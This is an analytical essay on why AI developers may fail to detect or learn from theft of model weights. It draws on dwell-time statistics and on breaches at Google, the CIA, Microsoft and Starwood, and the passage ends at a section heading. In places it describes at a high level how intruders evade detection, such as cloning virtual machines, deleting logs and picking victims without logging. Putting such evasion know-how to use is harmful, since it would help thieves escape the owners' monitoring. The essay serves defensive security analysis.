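# Undetected theft of AI model weights and the limits of learning from breaches

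## What does an organization need in order to learn from a breach?

An organization learns from a breach when it changes its defenses because an intruder got into its computer systems. Many organizations improve this way, since a breach exposes a weakness that they had missed or had put off repairing. But an organization must first find out that the breach happened, which research on the subject mostly takes for granted. It may not find out if a thief copies a file and leaves the original in place. AI developers, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models, face this risk because one of their most valuable possessions, the model weights, is a set of files.

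### What a copied model contains

The model behind a chatbot consists of a long list of numbers, called the model weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with whatever the user types. Training starts from roughly random values and adjusts them, over weeks or months on thousands of specialized chips, until the output becomes useful. The developer then saves the weights in files and loads those files onto the machines that will run the model. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single disk drive.

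Copying a model's weights costs far less than producing them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, notes that the weights stem from large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and that a thief who takes them gets "direct access to the crown jewels" of the developer's work. The thief still needs suitable chips and the model's architecture, which specifies how to combine the weights, but the weight file reveals much of the architecture. An answer in the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* points out that the file lists its arrays of numbers with their sizes, and probably with descriptive names.

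Someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished product but not the ability to make the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a developer can keep as discrete files on secured servers, with know-how, which is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights reveal only some of that know-how. A developer that sells access through its own servers can filter requests and suspend customers, but it can't do either for a copy on someone else's machines. Whoever holds the copy can also retrain it until it no longer refuses harmful requests.

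The owner also cannot get the stolen copy back in any useful sense. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models whose developers publish the weights on purpose, treats their release as irreversible. Theft is likewise irreversible once the thief has made a second copy.

Theft of model weights is unauthorized copying, so the developer has nothing missing to notice. Sending a file to another computer leaves the original unchanged, and the model keeps answering customers from the same weights at the same speed. Exfiltration, the movement of data out of an organization's systems without permission, completes the theft.

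### From a loss to a changed defense

Between a loss and a better defense lies a chain of events, a feedback loop, with five steps:

1. A loss occurs.
2. The loss leaves a trace.
3. Someone notices the trace.
4. Investigators establish what the intruder took and how.
5. The organization changes its defenses.

A breach requires only an attacker and a weakness they can exploit. If no attacker has tried yet, the weakness remains, and nobody can learn of it from a breach.

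A breach leaves a trace only if the organization has prepared to record it, because computers log only what they are set to log and keep the logs only as long as someone pays to store them. Even organizations with a lot to protect have neglected this. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) found that the agency did not monitor user activity on the network that held its hacking tools.

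For anyone to notice a breach, a person or program has to examine the records, and someone then has to interpret an odd entry correctly. Large technology companies can fail to do this too. In 2023, an espionage group broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for 25 organizations. According to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, the group had access from 15 May, and Microsoft began to investigate after a customer complained on 16 June. The dwell time, which is the interval between an intruder's first access and the victim's discovery, was about a month. The breach was also a case of external detection, in which an outsider raises the alarm.

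The same intrusion shows that an organization can notice a breach and still fail to explain it. The hackers had obtained a signing key, a digital secret that let them grant themselves access to nearly any account on the service. After months of investigation, Microsoft still did not know how they had obtained it, The Record reported, citing the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel. Microsoft canceled the key on 24 June, but it could only guess at the weakness that had exposed the key, and a repair based on a guess may leave the actual weakness in place.

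The last step, changing the defenses, can fail through neglect. Researchers have studied it less than the analysis and planning that come before it. *Learning from cyber security incidents* (Patterson, Nurse and Franqueira, 2023) reviews 30 relevant studies selected from 3,986 articles. Those studies describe superficial investigations of causes and little effort to ensure that anyone carries out the lessons. The review found no organization checking whether its changes reduced later incidents. For a follow-up, *I don't think we're there yet* (2024), the same researchers interviewed 34 security practitioners in the United Kingdom. The barriers that came up included defensiveness and reviews that treat symptoms. The researchers use an old distinction from organizational theory between single-loop and double-loop learning. If an intruder got in through a server that nobody was monitoring, a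 company engaged in single-loop learning would add that server to the monitoring list. In double-loop learning, it would ask which decisions and structures left the server off the list, which gives it a chance of finding other unmonitored servers.

*Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (Pope and Sillito, 2026) gives a more favorable picture, based on 477 incident reports from 2015 to 2024 at Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia. Engineers completed most of the changes they had proposed, although the median change took more than twice as long as ordinary work. About 30% of the 1,362 proposed actions weren't linked to any task or code, so it is harder to tell whether they were carried out. But the findings are a poor guide to thefts, because the incidents were mostly service failures, which engineers learn about when something stops working.

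The whole literature on learning from incidents is limited to those that somebody noticed. The standard model that Pope and Sillito describe has four stages: analyzing an incident, planning changes, carrying them out and evaluating them. All four come after the incident has been detected. Patterson and her colleagues remark that some incidents stay undetected, but a study of how organizations learn from incidents can hardly include the ones that nobody knows about. The evidence of weak follow-through therefore comes from organizations that at least had the chance to learn.

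### Google and the Aurora intrusion

Google got through all five steps after an intrusion in late 2009 known as Operation Aurora. *Unmasking the Hackers and Cyber Spies Who Breached Google*, Literary Hub's excerpt from a book by the journalist Nicole Perlroth, reconstructs the discovery. Google had just put new automatic alarms across its network, and they went off incessantly, almost always for harmless reasons. On a Monday afternoon in mid-December, an intern on the security team looked at one more alarm and put it down to "another intern" wandering where he should not. Over the next hours, the signal spread from one employee's computer to another. Engineers in Zurich followed it during the California night, and by the next morning the security team was treating it as an attack.

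Few companies could match the scale of the investigation that followed. Google called in Mandiant, which specializes in responding to intrusions, and eventually put about 250 employees on the case. They traced the entry to staff in the Beijing office who had clicked a link in a chat message. The link led to a website that exploited a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser.

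Google disclosed the breach on 12 January 2010. *A new approach to China* (2010) dates the detection to mid-December, acknowledges the theft of intellectual property and reports that the same campaign had targeted at least twenty other large companies. By the time of the disclosure, Google had already used what it learned to change its infrastructure.

The larger change took years. Google's network, like most corporate networks of the time, had given devices broad access simply because they were inside it. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) explains that an intruder who gets past the outer defenses of such a network has fairly easy access to everything behind them. The paper describes Google's replacement, also called BeyondCorp, which checks each request against information about the employee and the device instead of granting access based on the network the employee connects from.

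Google's accounts differ on how much Aurora contributed to this redesign. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, credited the attack in a speech, saying that it had shown Google it was "doing cybersecurity wrong" and that BeyondCorp followed (Walker, 2022). An earlier account, written for companies that wanted to copy the system, dates the rethinking to 2011 and never mentions Aurora (Google, 2019). It lists security worries alongside practical ones, such as employees who worked from home or on their phones and disliked the remote-access software, and adds that the basics alone took several years. Both accounts can be true. Google's security overhaul after the breach is well documented, but this reform had other causes too, and Walker, speaking twelve years after the breach, may have simplified the story.

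According to Walker, some of the other companies had not discovered the attacks, and others had not wanted to disclose them. Google was still notifying these companies in January 2010. A company that had noticed nothing could not begin to learn until Google notified it, however conscientious its managers were. Google's own discovery was partly luck, since its alarms were new and its staff were still learning to read them. But Google had installed the alarms before it knew of Aurora, so it made at least one useful improvement without learning from this breach.

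### Ransom notes, bank balances and copied files

Whether anyone notices a breach depends a good deal on the kind of loss. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock the victim's files and demand money to release them, so they have to make themselves known. Ransomware severely disrupted the British Library's services in October 2023, and recovery was still going on more than two years later, according to Databarracks' *Key resilience lessons*. The library didn't need a tripwire to learn of the attack, and it published a detailed review of what happened.

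Theft of money is harder to notice, but it lowers a balance, so someone who reconciles the accounts will find that the figures don't match. An embezzler can hide small sums for years, but the shortfall stays in the books for a later auditor to find.

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so its owner can't detect the theft by checking whether anything is missing. Any evidence comes from how the file was copied, such as a login at an odd hour or a burst of traffic leaving the network, and a careful thief can try to make those look ordinary. In the Aurora theft, Google still had everything that was stolen, and the theft was discovered because an intruder was moving from machine to machine.

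### The argument

From these pieces one can build an argument that a developer may fail to learn from theft even if it has every intention of doing so:

1. Thieves can copy model weights without causing a loss that the owner would see.
2. Capable thieves avoid notice and use the copy in private.
3. Developers reform their security after breaches that they know about.
4. So a developer that is willing to reform may never receive the signal that would prompt it.

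The claim that copying is invisible is right about the files, which stay where they were. It is less clear that the developer would miss the theft, because it might notice terabytes moving across a monitored network. How soon AI developers have noticed their own past incidents helps show whether they would notice their model weights leaving.

Whether a thief keeps the theft secret depends on motive. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post that Dave Banerjee describes as hastily written, gives several reasons for secrecy. A state that sold public access to a stolen model could not match the original developer on price, and exposure of the theft would harm its diplomatic relations. The owner could also recognize the model, for instance by using a secret passphrase it had trained the model to respond to. And developers would tighten security after a known theft, so the thief might have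 only "one chance", though Banerjee would not be surprised if there were many. He allows for exceptions, since activists might publish the weights on principle and a thief might sell them to another government. The premise that thieves stay quiet therefore fits a state that wants the model for its own use better than it fits thieves in general. Banerjee reasons from incentives and cites no cases, so the evidence has to come from how long intruders go unnoticed, what revealed the thefts that were found years later, and what could reveal a missed theft afterwards.

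His point about the single chance also suggests that a thief's secrecy depends partly on how the victim is expected to respond. If thieves stay quiet partly because exposure would bring reform, then a developer known to react strongly gives them more reason to stay quiet. A developer's willingness to reform does not make it more likely to learn of a theft, and may make it less likely.

The premise about reform is the easiest to challenge. Google's overhaul after Aurora supports the claim that known breaches lead to reform, but the conclusion requires the stronger claim that little else does. Google's alarms count against that stronger claim, because they were already in place when the intruders set them off. Any developer that tightened its security because of a rule, a test or a breach at another organization would also count against it, by showing that security can improve when a developer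 never observes a loss of its own.

The conclusion is easy to accept because it says only that something "may" be true. A developer that has detected no theft could be secure or could have missed a theft, and it can't tell which from the inside. How worried it should be, and how far the argument holds, depend on what can be inferred from a record without detected thefts.

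## How long do intruders go unnoticed?

The most familiar figures on dwell time come from Mandiant, which Google called in after Aurora and has since bought. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports a median of 14 days for the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. That median combines extortionists, who announce themselves, with spies, who stay quiet, and it leaves out every intrusion that nobody has found. It therefore doesn't establish that most victims soon learn of the intruder and can start repairing whatever let them in. A thief who copied model weights and told no one would either resemble the spies or go undetected and be missing from the data.

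### What Mandiant found in 2025

Of the victims, 52% found the first evidence themselves, after a median of 9 days. Police, security companies and other outsiders alerted another 34%, after a median of 25 days (26 in one of the report's charts). The remaining 14% heard from the attacker, typically through a ransom note.

When victims learned of the intrusion from the attacker, the median time to discovery was seven days. That number measures how quickly extortionists make contact, since a victim with no means of detection would have learned just as soon. In a 2025 campaign against users of Oracle's business software, intruders got in by August and sent emails in September saying that they had stolen documents. A thief who wanted only the documents would not have needed to send those emails.

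Detection times also varied widely around the median. Victims learned of 41.5% of the intrusions within a week and another 20.1% within a month. A further 26.7% went unnoticed for one to six months, and 11.6% for longer, about half of those for more than a year.

Spies account for many of the long cases. Espionage went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, or about four months. The median was the same for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false or stolen identities and send their pay to the regime. These workers have real accounts and a reason to use them, so there is no break-in to notice. Espionage groups are also harder to notice because they log in with stolen passwords and use administrative tools already on the network. For a state that wants a model for its own use, four months is a better starting estimate than two weeks, though it covers only spies who were caught.

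Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM lasted longer still, 393 days on average. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder return at will, and Mandiant attributes the campaign to a suspected espionage group linked to China. Security teams rely heavily on monitoring software installed on each computer, but many of the appliances that route traffic or admit remote users can't run it, so the group put its backdoor there. With valid passwords, it then reached the servers that host an organization's virtual machines (computers simulated in software). It cloned the machines that stored credentials and read the clones without switching them on. The monitoring software on the originals raised no alarm because the intruders had not touched them.

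### Why other counts differ

*Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors* (Guo, Zhang and Quan, 2025) cites a 2024 IBM survey in which organizations took roughly 200 days on average to detect a data breach. That is far longer than Mandiant's 2024 median of 11 days.

Part of the gap arises because very long cases raise a mean much more than a median. Assigning each of Mandiant's 2025 cases the midpoint of its time band gives a mean of about 115 days, eight times the median. The 6% of cases that lasted over a year account for more than half of that mean. The estimate is crude because many of those cases may have ended soon after one year, but even if they averaged only a year and a half, the mean would still be about 85 days.

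The two sources also count different things. IBM's figure is for data breaches, while Mandiant's covers any targeted intrusion it investigates. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in only 40% of its 2025 cases. If a victim catches an intruder on the second day, before any data has been taken, the case lowers Mandiant's median but may never appear in a survey about breaches.

Security firms that define dwell time in nearly the same way can still report different figures. For 2016, Trustwave reported a median of 49 days from intrusion to detection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Median Dwell Time for Hackers Drops to 49 Days* (2017), while Mandiant reported 99. The difference was largest for intrusions that victims detected themselves, at 16 days for Trustwave and 80 for Mandiant. Each firm measured only its own clients, and neither group was a random sample of all victims.

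### When the logs run out

An organization that discovers an old intrusion has to work out from its logs how the intrusion began. Mandiant notes that many organizations save money by keeping logs for only 90 days. If one of them discovers an intruder on day 393, its oldest entry dates from day 303, and the record of the first ten months is gone. If it kept logs for 360 days, it would still lose the first 33 days, including the break-in. Monitoring software usually keeps detailed activity records for 7 to 30 days, although it often keeps alerts for 180 days or more.

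Google Cloud reports that in many of the BRICKSTORM investigations, the average dwell time was longer than victims kept their logs, so the traces of the original break-in were gone. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that logs on remote-access equipment are often not kept long enough to show how the intruders got in. Kutscher (2026), announcing Mandiant's results in *M-Trends 2026*, notes that such devices have little storage. Some intruders also hide their traces by deleting login entries, changing the dates on files and running their programs only in memory.

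Once the logs are gone, the feedback loop stops at its fourth step, and the victim has to guess what to fix, as Microsoft did after the theft of its signing key. The victim may also be unable to tell what the intruder took. In one of Mandiant's cases, the client's logging made all traffic from a compromised part of its network to the cloud appear to come from a single address, so investigators could not separate the compromised machines' traffic from everyone else's. An AI developer in that position might see that a large amount of data had left without learning whether it included the weights.

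The record of a theft may expire well before anyone looks for it, because intruders tend to copy data early. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security*, searched a public database of breaches for the time between the break-in and the first theft of data. They found exact values for five incidents, ranging from two days to two months. In the two-month case, the victim discovered the intrusion a year after the break-in, about ten months after the theft began. If the victim kept logs for only 90 days, the record of the first copying would have been deleted about seven months before the discovery. Five incidents can't establish a typical delay, but none of these intrusions was clearly discovered before the theft.

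Investigators measure dwell time from the earliest evidence of the intruder they can find, so if logs of earlier activity have expired, the measured time is shorter than the true one. The BRICKSTORM average of 393 days may therefore be too low.

### Intrusions that nobody has found

Dwell time ends with discovery, so dwell-time data leave out any intrusion that nobody has discovered. Statisticians call the resulting bias truncation. It can be very large even when every figure in a dataset is correct.

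In a hypothetical example, intruders break into 100 organizations. Defenders find 40 of the intrusions after 7 days and 20 after 400 days, and they never find the other 40. A dataset of the 60 discovered intrusions has a median of 7 days, because 40 of them lasted 7 days. The median for all 100 is 400 days, because the 50th and 51st longest both lasted 400 days when the undiscovered intrusions are counted as the longest. If defenders had missed more than half of the intrusions, the full median would have no finite value, but the dataset could still have shown 7 days.

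Medical researchers face a related problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know how many people enrolled, so they can count each survivor as having lived at least until the end of the trial. Nobody has a list of everyone who has had an intruder, so the 60 discovered cases would look the same whether defenders had missed 40 intrusions or 4,000.

Truncation can also make an improvement in detection look like a decline. Suppose that, in the same example, a new scanning tool uncovers 25 of the 40 hidden intrusions after 700 days. The dataset now contains 85 cases, and the reported median has risen from 7 days to 400 because defenders found more intruders.

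Something similar may have contributed to the rise from 11 to 14 days in 2025. Mandiant began responding to the BRICKSTORM intrusions in March of that year, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*, and many had started long before. Google expected companies to keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two more years. Mandiant groups cases by the year of the investigation, so its figures for 2023 and 2024 could not include intruders already inside whom nobody had noticed yet.

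### Why the median fell from 416 days to 14

The long-term trend looks much more encouraging than the latest rise. In 2011, when Mandiant's series begins, the median intruder went unnoticed for over a year, and victims almost always learned of the intrusion from someone else.

| Year of investigation | Median, all cases (days) | Median, internal detection (days) | Median, external detection (days) | Share detected internally |
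|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
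| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

The optimistic interpretation is that defenders have become much better at their work. RSA Conference's *Organizations Are Detecting Threats Faster than Ever Before* interprets the fall to 24 days in 2020 this way and calls it a significant milestone for the industry. Organizations have bought better tools since 2011 and hired people to watch them, so at least some of the decline probably came from that.

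But the median can also fall because the mix of intruders has changed. Suppose a company investigates 70 intrusions in one year. Thirty are noisy, like ransomware, and last 7 days, while 40 are quiet and last 300 days. The median is 300 days. The next year, the company investigates 60 noisy intrusions and 40 quiet ones. The median falls to 7 days, even though the quiet intruders still stayed for 300 days.

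Mandiant's consultants attributed the fall in median dwell time from 78 days to 56 in 2019 to better detection programs and a continued rise in disruptive attacks, such as ransomware, that tend to have short dwell times (Security MEA, *FireEye releases FireEye Mandiant M-Trends 2020 report*, 2020). CISO MAG reports similar explanations for the fall to 24 days a year later, citing better detection and a surge in ransomware and other extortion. Neither account shows how much of the fall came from each cause.

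The 2025 data suggest that ransomware does not explain the whole decline. It made up only 13% of Mandiant's cases that year. Victims learned of 59% of the other cases within 30 days, compared with 31% of all cases, including ransomware, in 2018. The share of intrusions that lasted more than six months also fell, from 32% in 2018 to 11.6% in 2025.

This is good evidence that ransomware was not the only cause, but other quick or noisy intrusions may also have become more common. Data-theft extortion, in which criminals threaten to publish files instead of locking them, accounted for another 10% of the 2025 cases. Among all intrusions that didn't involve ransomware, the attackers themselves still revealed one in ten. The share of long intrusions can also fall while their number stays the same. In the example, quiet cases fell from 57% of the total to 40%, though none of them ended sooner.

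The best evidence that detection has improved comes from intrusions that organizations discovered themselves, which excludes those revealed by an attacker's ransom note. The median time to detection in these cases fell from 80 days in 2016 to 9 in 2025. Some of that drop may reflect intruders who were easier to spot, but a ninefold fall is hard to explain without some improvement in monitoring.

The rise in the share of internal detection deserves more caution. Most of it had happened by 2017, when the share reached 62%, and it has moved up and down since. Between 2024 and 2025 alone, internal detection rose from 41% to 60% of Mandiant's cases in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and from 31% to 49% in Japan and the Asia-Pacific region. Defenders across two large regions are unlikely to have improved that much in a year, so much of the change probably comes from which organizations were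 attacked and which of them hired Mandiant.

Mandiant's full report attributes the latest rise in dwell times to the number of cases involving spies, North Korean workers and others who want lasting access, which is a change in the mix of intruders. Kutscher instead mentions growing sophistication in evading defenses, which would mean that similar intruders have become harder to catch. Both can be true. A series of dwell times for espionage cases alone would be more useful to an AI developer than either explanation, because it would show whether defenders have become faster at catching the intruders who most want to stay hidden. The overall median can't show that, because it could fall to a day if enough extortionists entered the data.

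### From an intrusion to a public record

Little public data is available for checking Mandiant's figures. Farhang and Grossklags used the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of incident reports in a standard format, which then held 5,856 entries. Of these, 1,795 involved hacking or malicious software. The format requires only the year of the incident, and just 473 of the 1,795 entries included any more information about timing. Only 150, about 8% of the 1,795, included an exact time to discovery.

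Among those 150, discovery took 198 days on average and six years at the longest. About a third of the victims discovered the attack within 60 days, and 72% within 198 days. These results look much worse than Mandiant's recent ones, but the selection of entries probably exaggerates the difference. Farhang and Grossklags excluded entries that gave a unit without a number, such as "minutes." Their list of incidents with known containment times includes many such entries, and the units are almost always seconds, minutes, hours or days, so the exclusion probably removed quick discoveries and raised the average.

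The database also contains entries that can't be right. Time to discovery and time to containment should both be measured from the break-in, so containment can't come first. Yet the entry for one September 2012 incident lists discovery after six months and containment after three. Farhang and Grossklags suspected that many contributors instead entered the time they had spent on recovery. They judged the timing data too thin for firm conclusions and called the lack of a larger effort to collect it a significant omission.

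A public database is so incomplete partly because it includes an incident only if someone detects it, someone reports it and someone records it. These three stages come from a 2016 account by Romanosky, which Guo and colleagues summarize. Detection is technically difficult, since many breaches have no immediate effect that the victim would notice. Companies also have little incentive to report breaches, because the news may alarm customers and investors.

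If companies detected 60% of intrusions and reported half of those, and a database recorded half of the reports, it would hold 15 of every 100 intrusions. A researcher could not tell from those 15 at which stage the other 85 were lost. Notification laws can increase reporting, but only of breaches that companies have detected. Guo and colleagues cite research showing that the number of recorded breaches in the United States grew substantially after states began to pass such laws.

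Mandiant avoids some of these losses because it sees intrusions that its clients never make public. But a victim must know or suspect enough to call for help, and must choose Mandiant, so a company that has noticed nothing is unlikely to appear in Mandiant's data.

### How large is the undetected share?

Estimating how many intrusions go undetected requires a group of intrusions whose number is known in advance, which incident data can't supply. Theoretical work can easily leave out undetected intrusions too. After finding so little data, Farhang and Grossklags built a mathematical model of a defender who periodically checks a system and an attacker who periodically breaks into it. The model assumes that a check made after a successful attack always uncovers it, given a fixed amount of time. They recognized that a real defender might still find nothing, but left that possibility to later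 work.

Their result is nevertheless instructive. Let A be the number of days between attacks, C the number between checks, T the time that detection takes and R the time needed to restore the system. If the checks are frequent enough for the defender to recover before the next attack, the defender controls the system for this share of the time:

(A − C/2 − T − R) / A

The formula doesn't include the time the attacker needs to break in, so in this situation a defender gains more control by shortening detection and recovery. If an attack comes every 365 days, a check runs every 30 days, detection takes 10 days and recovery takes 5, the defender is in control for 335 days of the year, or 92%.

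The 92% figure is a fair measure of success when criminals want to misuse a server, but a poor one when somebody wants to copy a file. The attacker still has the system for an average of 30 days, and regaining control does not undo any copying done in that time. A developer needs to catch the thief before the copying finishes, which is a stricter requirement than a low average dwell time.

In this literature, the closest thing to a measurement of how much goes undetected is a test of antivirus software by the security company Damballa, which Farhang and Grossklags cite. A leading antivirus product scanned more than 200,000 samples of malicious software over six months. It missed almost half of them on the day they arrived, and 15% remained undetected after 180 days. Because Damballa already had the samples, it could count the ones the product missed, which nobody can do with ordinary incident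 data.

The 15% is not an estimate of how many thefts go undetected. It counts programs, and a single breach may involve dozens of them or none. It is too pessimistic in that a victim whose antivirus software misses a program may still notice strange traffic or an unexpected login. But it is also too optimistic, because Damballa could test only software that someone had already collected, which excluded the best-hidden programs, and because an intruder who uses stolen passwords and the victim's own tools may leave nothing for antivirus software to scan. The test is also at least nine years old, and Damballa had a commercial interest in showing that antivirus software falls short, since it sold a different kind of detection product.

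Notices from outsiders give a rougher indication. Leaving aside the intrusions that attackers announced, outsiders were the first to alert the victim in about 40% of Mandiant's 2025 cases. The victims' own defenses had not detected the intruder by then, though some victims might have done so a week later and others might never have. The 40% can't be used to estimate how many intrusions everyone missed, because outsiders don't come across intrusions at random. They are more likely to learn of one if the intruder reuses equipment from another attack or offers the stolen data for sale, and a thief who keeps the copy private leaves them less to find.

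## What revealed the thefts that were found years later?

On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks, a group that publishes leaked documents, announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools. An employee had apparently copied them about a year earlier, and the agency learned of the theft from the announcement. The CIA task force that investigated concluded that if the thief had taken the tools for a hostile state, which would not have published them, "we might still be unaware of the loss."

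A long-hidden theft can come to light when the stolen material is published, or when the thief uses it where the owner can see. Investigators working for a different victim may come across the theft, or the thief may happen to set off an alarm. A government may also obtain intelligence on the thief, for instance by reading his messages. Some of these routes depend more than others on what the thief does after making the copy. This matters to an AI developer because someone who wanted model weights for private use might do very little afterwards that anyone would see.

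### The CIA's hacking tools

The tools were on a software development network at the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the CIA unit that built them. The task force estimated that the employee took at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes, but the agency could not tell how much within that range. The low estimate is about a tenth the size of a two-terabyte AI model, and the high estimate is 17 times its size.

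The center had too few records to narrow that range. It did not monitor users or properly audit its servers, and its staff shared administrator passwords, so it might not have been possible to trace a logged action to one person. It had no effective controls on portable drives, and users could access old data indefinitely. The task force admitted to making "educated assumptions" about both the timing and the size of the theft. Yet the network had met every CIA requirement in force at the time. The task force thought the agency would have been just as unaware of a theft of most of the data on its comparable systems.

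Investigators worked out what the thief had taken partly from what WikiLeaks published. By October 2017, WikiLeaks had described 35 tools, using material from a source code store and a site where staff shared documents. The task force concluded that WikiLeaks had everything from both. It had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have a third collection, the "Gold" folder of finished versions. That folder was better protected, and at several terabytes it was harder to export. WikiLeaks was also releasing older versions of tools when Gold held newer ones that were easier to use. This last clue assumes that WikiLeaks would have published its best material, though WikiLeaks claimed to be holding back most of its archive. If the thief had kept the tools private, the investigators would not have had that clue.

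A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* (2020) quotes a blog that followed the trial of Joshua Schulte, the former CIA programmer accused of the theft. According to the blog, prosecutors presented evidence that he had copied a backup file several months old, and the CIA later became more certain of how much he took. A comment quoting a blog is weak evidence for those details, but a jury did convict Schulte in 2022. The improved estimate is also plausible, because investigators who know roughly what a thief took, and when, can search old disks and backups that they would otherwise have had no reason to examine.

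The task force wrote that the CIA "might" still be unaware, so there may be other ways to catch a thief who doesn't publish what they stole. It found that the agency had failed to act in a coordinated way on warning signs about one or more people with access to secrets. Better handling of those signs could have exposed an insider without WikiLeaks.

Jake Williams, a former engineer at the National Security Agency (NSA), took the report as a reason not to trust governments with secret means of reading encrypted messages. In TechTarget's *CIA unaware of Vault 7 theft until WikiLeaks dump*, he said that since someone may have leaked 34 terabytes undetected, leaking such a small secret could be trivially easy. Microsoft has lost a similarly small secret.

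### A key that worked only on Microsoft's servers

The signing key used in the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft email accounts, which Microsoft had created in 2016, was so short that copying it would not have noticeably increased network traffic. The theft was discovered because the hackers had to send signatures made with the key to Microsoft's own servers to read anyone's mail, and a customer was watching one of the logs that recorded this access.

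That customer was the US State Department. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the department had paid for a premium license that included a log of access to messages in its mailboxes. Its analysts had used this log to work out which programs normally opened mail, and had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for departures from that pattern. They saw anomalies on 15 June, and the alert went off several times on 16 June. The activity could have been mistaken for normal use, and the alert had given false alarms before, but the analysts investigated.

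Few if any of the other victims had bought the same logs. For example, Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that hackers had accessed the department's email, and later records dated their first access to 6 June. When the department asked for its past logs, Microsoft could not supply the premium ones because it had not collected them for customers without the license.

The hackers would therefore probably have gone undetected for longer if they had avoided the State Department. Microsoft believes they were already limiting themselves to reduce the risk of detection. The key, combined with another flaw, could open almost any account on the service, yet they entered the mail of only 22 organizations, by the Board's count, and about 500 individuals. The US cybersecurity agency CISA concluded that they could not have avoided creating entries in the mail log. To keep those entries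 from being noticed, they could only choose victims who were unlikely to have the log or read it.

Nobody has established when the key was stolen from Microsoft. The dwell time of about a month covers only the period when the intruders were reading email. Microsoft suspects that the same group took the key during an earlier intrusion, between April and August 2021, when it entered the corporate network through an engineer's compromised laptop. If so, the theft of the key went unnoticed for about two years, but Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting the two intrusions. The start of the email access is also uncertain, because 15 May is about 30 days before the discovery and logs were normally kept for 30 days. The Board heard that the access may have begun earlier.

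Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the hackers had obtained the key, ranging from an insider who stole it during its creation to a quantum computer that could break the encryption. For each one, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that the same method would no longer work, and that Microsoft would now detect it. In September 2023 the company announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. By November it had told the Board that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the public statement until March 2024. For those six months, other companies trying to learn from the breach had an inaccurate explanation.

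The hackers' methods should not have been a surprise. Google told the Board that it had linked at least one entity connected with the hackers to the group behind Aurora. That group had searched for the source code of login systems and for the places where companies kept their keys. Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft had been replacing its older keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. The 2016 key, which it had meant to retire in March 2021, therefore still worked in 2023.

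Using stolen model weights would not expose a thief the way using a stolen signing key can. A signing key is useful only when someone presents its signatures to the owner's servers, so each use creates a record the owner could examine. But a thief can run a copied model on his own machines, where the developer keeps no logs.

### Starwood's guest database

In July 2014, intruders entered the network of Starwood, a hotel company that Marriott bought two years later. They stayed until September 2018, and for four years nobody noticed them. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleges that they installed malicious software on more than 480 systems at 58 locations, including programs that recorded what employees typed.

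An alert finally went off in Starwood's system on 7 September 2018. It came from a tool that monitored certain database tables containing payment card details, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's account of the British regulator's decision. Accenture, the contractor that managed the database, told Marriott the next day. The tool worked as intended, but it was chance that the intruders touched a table it monitored. A spy could also use guest records to follow people's travel, and a thief who wanted only the names and dates of stays might have left the card tables alone and avoided that alert.

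The alert did not stop the theft or reveal its size. On 10 September, three days after the alert, the intruders exported more guest information. They had been saving data from the reservation system in files on Starwood's machines, possibly to copy them out. *Marriott CEO apologizes for data breach, unsure if China responsible* (Dissent, 2019) quotes a news report that Arne Sorenson, Marriott's chief executive, testified that investigators had no evidence of access to guest data until mid-November, about ten weeks after the alert. The final estimate was up to 383 million guests.

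Starwood had missed an earlier chance to discover the breach. In November 2015, it disclosed that it had found malware designed to steal card details, and said that its reservation database was unaffected. By then, the other intruders had been in its network for about 16 months. A search for one intruder does not necessarily uncover others, so finding one may give an organization false confidence in its defenses.

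The discoveries also led to less improvement than expected. The FTC alleges that an examiner assessing Starwood's systems after the four-year breach found failures similar to those behind the earlier breach, including weak firewall controls and unencrypted card data. Another breach, of Marriott's own network, began in September 2018, the same month as the alert, and went undetected until February 2020, according to Hunton's *FTC and Coalition of State Attorneys General Announce Settlements with Marriott*. These are allegations from a case that Marriott settled. If they are true, they weaken the premise that companies reform after breaches they know about, because the combined company missed another breach for 17 months despite two known ones at Starwood.

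### NXP and the airline

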